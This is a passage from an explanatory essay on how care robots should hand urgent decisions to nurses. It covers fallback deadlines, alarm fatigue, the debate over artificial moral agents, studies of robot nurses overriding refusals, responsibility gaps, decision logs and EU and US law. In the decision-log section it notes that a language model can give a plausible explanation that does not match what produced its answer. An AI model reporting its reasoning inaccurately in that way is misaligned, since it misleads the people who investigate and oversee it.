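5. If nobody answers by a set time, it carries out a fallback that people chose in advance.

Developers can easily overlook how a robot detects that it needs to call a person. If its software misreads a situation, the robot may never call anyone. In tests, many planning models seldom generated requests for help, even when an instruction was ambiguous. Developers can add triggers that don't depend on the model's assessment, such as an abnormal motor current or any refusal of a listed drug.

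A nurse can respond much faster when the robot's alert includes the problem, the time left and what will happen if she does nothing, as in "Left arm failing, lowering patient to floor in 40 seconds unless you cancel". If the alert is only "Error, room 12", she has to work out the rest when she gets there.

The deadline follows from simple arithmetic. If the robot can hold the man safely for T seconds, the fallback takes d seconds and the designers want a margin of m seconds, the longest it can wait is:

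T − d − m

Suppose the failing arm will last 90 seconds, lowering him takes 20 seconds and the safety margin is 10. The robot can then wait 60 seconds. A nurse needs 5 seconds to notice the alert, 60 to walk over and 15 to understand the problem, which adds up to 80 and is too long. If the robot has her location, it should start lowering him at once, because waiting would only use up the arm's strength. If she is a 15-second walk away, it can wait for her.

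The time available differs enormously between cases.

| Situation | Time available | Time for a person to take over | Sensible arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person falls | About a second | Several seconds, even for someone watching a screen | The robot acts on rules that people set earlier |
| An arm fails in mid-transfer | Seconds to a few minutes | A minute or more if the nurse is elsewhere | The robot holds him, calls, and lowers him at the deadline |
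| Cardiac arrest | Minutes, with the chance of survival falling throughout | A minute or more | The robot or a bystander starts CPR while the alert goes out |
| A refused seizure drug | Usually hours | Minutes | A nurse takes the whole decision |

The American Heart Association estimates that the chance of surviving a sudden cardiac arrest drops by roughly 7 to 10% for every minute without CPR or a defibrillator. Even a prompt handover therefore lowers the patient's chance of survival if nobody treats them in the meantime.

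An implanted defibrillator typically needs several seconds to charge and delivers its shock soon afterwards, so a doctor has no time to decide whether to give it. People can make that decision only in advance, by programming the device or switching it off. A care home can also decide in advance what a lifting robot should do, by agreeing with each resident before the first transfer whether they would rather risk a bruise or a longer wait in the robot's arms.

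### Alarm fatigue and slow takeovers

Hospitals already have machines that call people too often. In 2014, Barbara Drew and colleagues reported on the heart and breathing monitors of 461 patients in five intensive care units in San Francisco. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms in 31 days. Audible alarms alone came to 187 per bed per day. Of the 12,671 abnormal heart rhythm alarms the team checked, 88.8% were false.

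Staff respond more slowly to alarms that rarely matter. In a 2017 study, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues reviewed video recordings covering 11,745 alarms from 100 patients at a children's hospital. Only 0.5% of the alarms needed action, and the nurses' median response time was 10.4 minutes. For alarms that signalled a lethal heart rhythm, it was 1.2 minutes. A robot could therefore benefit from a distinct alarm that it uses only when someone is in immediate danger. If it also used that alarm for minor problems, such as a refused vitamin, staff would soon respond to it more slowly.

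When real faults are rare, even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose an arm fails in one lift in 1,000, and the robot detects 99% of failures but also raises a false alarm in 2% of normal lifts. In 1,000 lifts, it will raise about 20 false alarms and one real one. A nurse who has answered 20 false alarms may well finish what she is doing before she answers the next. The robot could reduce false alarms by checking a reading twice, but that leaves less time for the handover.

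Someone who is not already paying attention also needs time to understand the situation. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control from an automated car when nothing urgent was happening, and they took between about 2 and 26 seconds. Ben Byford, who co-wrote the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, cites research on driverless cars according to which it is overly optimistic to expect people to stay alert during a ride. He concludes that it may be safer never to hand control back at short notice.

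A nurse or doctor could instead take over by remote control, without having to walk to the robot. Song Xu and colleagues (2014) found in a surgical simulator that delays of up to about 200 milliseconds had little effect on performance, although surgeons could not work properly with delays near a second. But even with a fast connection, a remote operator still has to work out what the arms are holding, which direction is down and how long the faulty motor will last. One operator may also be watching several robots, and a power cut could make them all call for help at once.

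### The case against robots that make moral choices

Some critics think robots should not make moral choices at all. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) examine the reasons given for building *artificial moral agents*, robots that reason about right and wrong without a person's input at the time. They find none of the reasons good enough and call for a moratorium on selling robots said to have this ability.

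Their argument rests on the difference between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home is in a morally charged situation because it could hurt a frail resident. People train it to be safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Similarly, a program called Corti listens to emergency calls and warns the operator if the caller's speech and breathing suggest a heart attack. Lives depend on the result, but the operator makes the decision and is responsible for it.

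A warning helps only if it changes what the person does. Stig Nikolaj Blomberg and colleagues tested Corti in a randomised trial in Copenhagen, published in 2021. Dispatchers who received its alerts recognised 93.1% of cardiac arrests, compared with 90.5% for those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. This doesn't undermine the critics' moral point, but a person in charge may not make good use of the machine.

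Van Wynsberghe and Robbins see most of the dangers that robots pose as safety problems. Engineers can make a dangerous robot safer, as they do with guards on lawnmowers and sensors on lift doors, or limit where people use it, just as chainsaws are kept out of day-care centres. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think that calling such a robot "moral" misleads users into thinking that it cares about them. They also see a contradiction in arguing that robots need ethics because they behave unpredictably, then asking the public to trust those robots.

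They also raise an objection that would apply even to a robot with excellent judgement. People may become better moral reasoners by practising, and those who leave their decisions to machines could lose the skill. A new nurse in a care home, for example, might not develop it if a robot always talked frightened residents through refusals.

Amanda Sharkey, a robot ethicist, wants designers to aim for "safe" machines and to stop misusing the word "ethical". She argues that robots lack the biological basis of human concern for others, so people should not put them in roles that require moral judgement. On this view, a robot could follow every rule about handling patients gently without understanding why a patient's fear matters.

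The philosopher Robert Sparrow and the aged-care consultant Linda Sparrow (*In the hands of machines?*, 2006) argue that almost every task in aged care also meets social and emotional needs, which robots cannot meet. Even a cleaner may be the only person a lonely resident talks to that day. They expect that when robots save labour, financial pressure will lead to less human contact, and they consider it unethical to replace real company with an imitation.

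They also doubted that robots would soon be able to lift people safely, because a machine strong enough to lift someone could also crush them. A robot that broke down partway through a lift, they wrote, would be "worse than no help at all". They would judge any plan to use care robots by whether older people wanted it after proper deliberation.

*Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 248 publications, some of which argue that robots could reduce neglect by relieving exhausted carers, and that during a pandemic an old person's alternative to a robot may be no company at all. The review deliberately does not weigh these claims against the Sparrows' concerns. Much depends on whether a home uses the time robots save for conversation or for cutting staff. If it cuts the night shift, every handover will also take longer.

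### The reply and the fourth glass of wine

In Poulsen and colleagues' joint reply to the critics, Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson accept the distinction between a morally charged situation and a moral role. But companies are already building machines that act on their own in ways that matter ethically, and the Andersons think these machines will behave better with ethical constraints.

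The Andersons also deny that ethics is only about preventing harm. A robot looking after a small child might be right to push him over if he was about to run in front of a car. They point to a shortage of carers as well. They think that if no trained person is available, an old person who wants to stay at home is better off with a robot that behaves ethically than with no help.

The two sides disagree most clearly over the case of an old person at home who asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whether the robot would be contributing to bad health or doing its job well. They think the answer depends on the people and circumstances, and that anyone who wants a robot to take part in such decisions must first be clear about what makes a robot good.

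The Andersons see an ordinary conflict between respect for autonomy and the duty to prevent harm, which a learned principle can resolve. They would also use the doctor's instructions. She may have asked the robot to contact her if the patient drinks more than a certain amount, because drinking that much could be a sign of depression or the alcohol could interact with his medicines. In that case, the robot should contact her and not bring the wine.

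Erica Neely, another co-author, thinks the answer depends on what the robot is for. If the person accepted the robot to look after their health, they have in effect agreed to some paternalism, and the robot should probably refuse to bring the wine. If the robot only substitutes for the person's arms and legs, it should bring the wine, much as a mechanical grabber picks up whatever its user points it at. She adds that patients can withdraw from treatment, and that for someone in palliative care the pleasure of the wine may matter more than the harm.

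The Andersons' answer is closer to the critics' position than it looks, because a person, the doctor, makes the important decision by setting the limit. But the doctor probably should not make it alone. A competent adult is entitled to drink more than his doctor recommends, and a robot that reports him is informing on him in his own home. The arrangement is much easier to defend if he agreed beforehand to both the limit and the call, as the injured Mia could with her rented robot.

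### Whether a robot's job can exclude moral choices

The remaining disagreement is about whether people can design a useful job for a robot that leaves out the moral choices. Fabio Fossa, another co-author of the reply, thinks this is impossible for some tasks. If a job requires moral judgement when a person does it, automating the whole job also automates that judgement. He gives the example of a robot that feeds a very weak patient without ever hurting her. She is thinking clearly and decides to stop eating, but the robot keeps feeding her, which is wrong even though it does so safely.

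The critics could reply that this robot needs a simple rule to stop when she refuses, not the ability to reason about ethics. Alejandro Rosas similarly says in the joint reply that programmers can work out from ethical principles what a robot should do in each situation, then give it only the resulting rules. This works well in a limited setting where they can foresee the situations, but it is less reliable when a robot moves around freely and meets cases that nobody considered.

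In the case of the woman with the tablets, the robot can leave most of the moral choice to people by reporting certain refusals to a nurse. The care home, her doctor and the woman herself still have to decide which refusals it should report, but they have plenty of time to do so.

The critics' approach has a drawback for the lifting robot. If a nurse stands beside it throughout the transfer, she can help decide whether to lower the man, but the robot is then close to an advanced hoist. If it lifts him while nobody is nearby, it may have to choose between a likely bruise and a possible fall before anyone else can decide. The home can ban unsupervised lifts or choose a fallback for each stage in advance. Hutler and colleagues would leave a task to trained professionals if it involves ethical complexities that a robot can't handle correctly. This supports banning unsupervised lifts until the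 fallbacks have worked in realistic tests.

The critics are largely right about decisions that can wait, and about lifts where a home can afford to have someone present. They have less to offer a person who lives alone and has nobody to lift them, because a ban may mean that person stays in bed.

### How people judge robots that act or hold back

Bertram Malle and colleagues tested whether people expect the same of robots as of humans. They described a runaway trolley that would kill four people unless a human or a robot sacrificed one other person. Participants expected the sacrifice more of the robot than of the human. They blamed the human more for making the sacrifice than for doing nothing. When the agent did nothing, they blamed the robot more than the human. In a later study that varied the robot's appearance, people blamed a mechanical-looking robot more for doing nothing than for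 making the sacrifice.

These results suggest that a designer can't assume people will forgive a robot for doing nothing. But they come from a dilemma in which a sacrifice saves several other people, whereas the man in mid-air and the woman with her tablets are each the only patient involved.

Michael Laakasuo and colleagues ran five experiments and a field study on a case closer to care work, in which a human or robot nurse had orders to forcibly medicate a patient who had refused. People accepted the decision to respect the refusal equally from both, but found the use of force less acceptable from the robot. They also trusted the human nurse more, whatever the decision.

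In *Ethics 4.0*, Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023) used a scenario without physical force. They randomly assigned 524 people, mostly from Brazil and Portugal, to one of eight versions of a story set in 2035. In the story, a woman with no cognitive problems refuses a drug because it is unpleasant. Lena, a nurse in some versions and a nursing robot in others, explains either the benefits of taking the drug or the harm of not taking it. She then either respects the woman's decision or tells her that she has to take it. Participants rated Lena on scales from 1 to 7.

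| Rating of Lena | Respects the refusal | Overrides the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Moral acceptability | 5.16 | 4.54 |
| Warmth | 4.88 | 3.39 |
| Competence | 4.83 | 5.14 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.11 | 5.37 |

People found Lena much warmer and more acceptable when she respected the refusal, but slightly more competent and trustworthy when she did not. The warmth gap was about five times the size of the competence gap. Whether Lena was a human or a robot made no significant difference to her acceptability, competence or trustworthiness, though the human Lena seemed a little warmer.

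This gives manufacturers an awkward incentive to build robots that overrule patients, because such robots may look more capable in a demonstration even though people think they behave less well. But the participants were volunteers from social networks, few of them had needed care themselves, and the story did not give the woman a strong reason for refusing.

Doing nothing also did badly in a much smaller study of an ordinary conflict. Robohub's *What should a robot do?* (2014) describes a survey about a delivery robot that meets someone at a lift. When the robot was carrying urgent mail, respondents most favoured it explaining this and asking whether the person was in a hurry, and least favoured it standing there silently. Only eight people took part, but their preference fits the tablet case, where asking takes little effort and may lead to an answer that suits everyone.

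Carers have more practical concerns. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (Londoño, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 298 people with healthcare experience, 152 in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile. Each person watched videos of four robots, which delivered supplies, helped patients into bed, measured vital signs or helped people walk. They then rated the robots on several seven-point scales and answered open questions.

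The carers liked all four robots. The one that helped patients into bed had an average overall rating of 5.5 in the American group and 6.1 in the other. But the carers expected it to be less useful at work than the delivery and monitoring robots, by about 0.3 points, and rated its behaviour as less ethical than the delivery and walking robots' behaviour. These differences are small. The study presented the bed robot as a machine that assists a caregiver, so the ratings don't show how carers would feel about leaving a patient alone with it.

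Their written answers address handover more directly. Many wanted a person to be able to intervene at any time. But one participant observed that someone who has to watch the robot while it lifts a patient can't do other work, so the robot might save little time. Another worried that staff who relied too much on a monitoring robot would miss signs that call for human judgement. If supervisors watch the robot less closely to save labour, they may be too slow to take over.

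### The responsibility gap and the Partnership Principle

One participant in Londoño and colleagues' study asked whether the nurse, the hospital or the manufacturer would be responsible if a robot malfunctioned during a transfer. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias named the difficult version of this problem the *responsibility gap*. We usually hold people responsible for a machine only if they could foresee and control what it did. When a robot has learned its behaviour, its makers may not have been able to foresee a particular action, the nurse may not have been able to stop it, and punishing the robot makes no sense.

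Many accidents would not leave such a gap in responsibility. Suppose the lifting robot drops the man. The arm's maker may have used a weak part, the software company may have tested only with manikins, the home may have skipped a service, and the nurse may have silenced an alarm. Each could have acted differently, so the difficulty is dividing responsibility among them. A gap remains only if everyone took reasonable care and the robot still did something nobody could have expected.

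The Andersons say the blame for a machine's unethical behaviour should fall on the people who design and build it. That gives manufacturers a strong reason to be careful, but this view is too simple if the home changed the robot's settings or left it alone with a patient against instructions. In the experiment by Soares and colleagues, participants rated the human nurse's responsibility at 4.44 and the robot nurse's at 3.30. The researchers did not ask who else, such as the doctor or the manufacturer, should answer for the robot's decision.

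A handover can also put the blame on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a human operator who takes the blame for a failure in a system they barely controlled, much as part of a car crumples to protect the rest. If the robot calls a nurse ten seconds before its arm gives way and the man it is holding falls, she will be on record as the person in charge. Responsibility should pass to her only if she had enough time, the relevant facts and a real ability to change the outcome.

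Hutler and colleagues focus on the person who uses the robot. Under their Partnership Principle, a nurse may assign a task to an autonomous robot only if she knows or reasonably believes that the robot will not violate her own obligations.

The practical reason is that partners who follow different rules can get in each other's way. In an adaptation of Kant's story, a murderer comes to the door looking for the owner of the house. A servant lies and says the owner is out, but the owner has meanwhile slipped out of the back door, where the murderer catches him. Both the servant and the owner were trying to save the owner's life, but neither could predict what the other would do. Similarly, a nurse might run to slide a mattress under the man just as the robot starts swinging him back towards the bed.

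The moral reason is that people should not avoid responsibility by delegating acts they shouldn't do themselves to someone with lower standards. A nurse who is not allowed to force tablets on a resident is not allowed to send a robot to do it either. Hutler and colleagues also imagine a man whose driverless car runs over a woman's foot. They think he should be morally responsible unless he could reasonably have believed that the car followed the same principles he would have followed as the driver, and they accept that this condition may be very hard to meet.

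That standard would be unfair to a night nurse who did not choose the robot and has never seen its code. She can reasonably believe it will behave properly only if the manufacturer has explained its fallbacks, and the home has tested them and trained her. The home should therefore bear most of the duty, since it decides whether to use the robot. For the principle to help her, the nurse must also be free to refuse to use the robot if she has good reason to think it unsafe for a particular patient.

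### Decision logs

Investigators can divide responsibility fairly only if they can find out what happened. In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots should carry an *ethical black box*, like an aircraft's flight recorder. The lifting robot's box would need to record the sensor readings, the options the robot compared, the harm it predicted from each, the versions of its software and settings, and the time of every alert and reply.

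Different entries would point to different causes of the same fall:

- If the motor readings stayed normal until the arm gave way, the sensor or the hardware was probably at fault.
- If the robot detected the fault but predicted that the arm would last 90 seconds when it lasted 20, the prediction was wrong.
- If its predictions were right but it treated a bruise as worse than a high risk of a fall, the people who set the weights have to explain their choice.
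- If it called for help in good time and the alert reached nobody, investigators should look at the network and the staffing.

When a language model makes the choice, the log should contain its inputs and the action it selected as well as any reasons it gave, because a model can write a plausible explanation that does not match what produced its answer. A complete log is intrusive, since it may contain pictures of a resident undressed or her private reasons for refusing a drug. The home can reduce the intrusion by keeping detailed recordings only from around the time of an incident and restricting who may open them.

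In the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, Winfield adds that an old person should be able to ask a robot why it just did something and get an answer in plain language. If the robot makes ethical choices, she should also be able to ask what it would do if she fell or forgot her medicine. The second question is especially useful because she can object to the answer before anything goes wrong.

### What the law requires

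The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the most detailed rules on human oversight. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, disregard its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

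That wording assumes a safe state exists. A provider of a lifting robot could reasonably argue that stopping should begin a controlled descent, since the Act requires oversight that suits the risks and the setting. But the Act does not specify what should happen to a patient in mid-air, so technical standards and the assessment of each product will have to settle it.

The Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Providers and organisations that use these systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. A hospital or care home must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A home that gave the alerts to an untrained night porter would probably breach this duty, even if he answered every one.

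These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, which include software that classifies emergency calls, such as Corti. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. The duties for medical devices may still change, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to regulate AI in these devices mainly through medical device law.

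A care robot that is not a medical device may come under the EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. If software with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data about its safety-related decisions, and these data must be kept for a year. A robot that only brings tablets and reports when someone refuses them might fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category, although it makes one of the most sensitive decisions discussed here.

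The EU has dealt with part of the responsibility gap by making compensation independent of blame. Its Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If a manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court can presume the product was defective, so manufacturers have good reason to keep usable logs.

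The United States has no equivalent of Article 14 for care robots. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a robot as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, and examines the safety of higher-risk devices before they go on sale. Since 2016, federal law has exempted some software that advises health professionals from device regulation, if they can independently review the reasons for its recommendations. The exemption encourages companies to leave the decision with a clinician, but it doesn't cover a robot that carries out the decision itself.

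In the United States, if a medical device may have contributed to a patient's death, the hospital or nursing home must report it to the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days. Federal rules also protect residents' right to refuse treatment in nursing homes that take part in Medicare or Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes. This right applies whether a nurse or a robot brings a resident's tablets.
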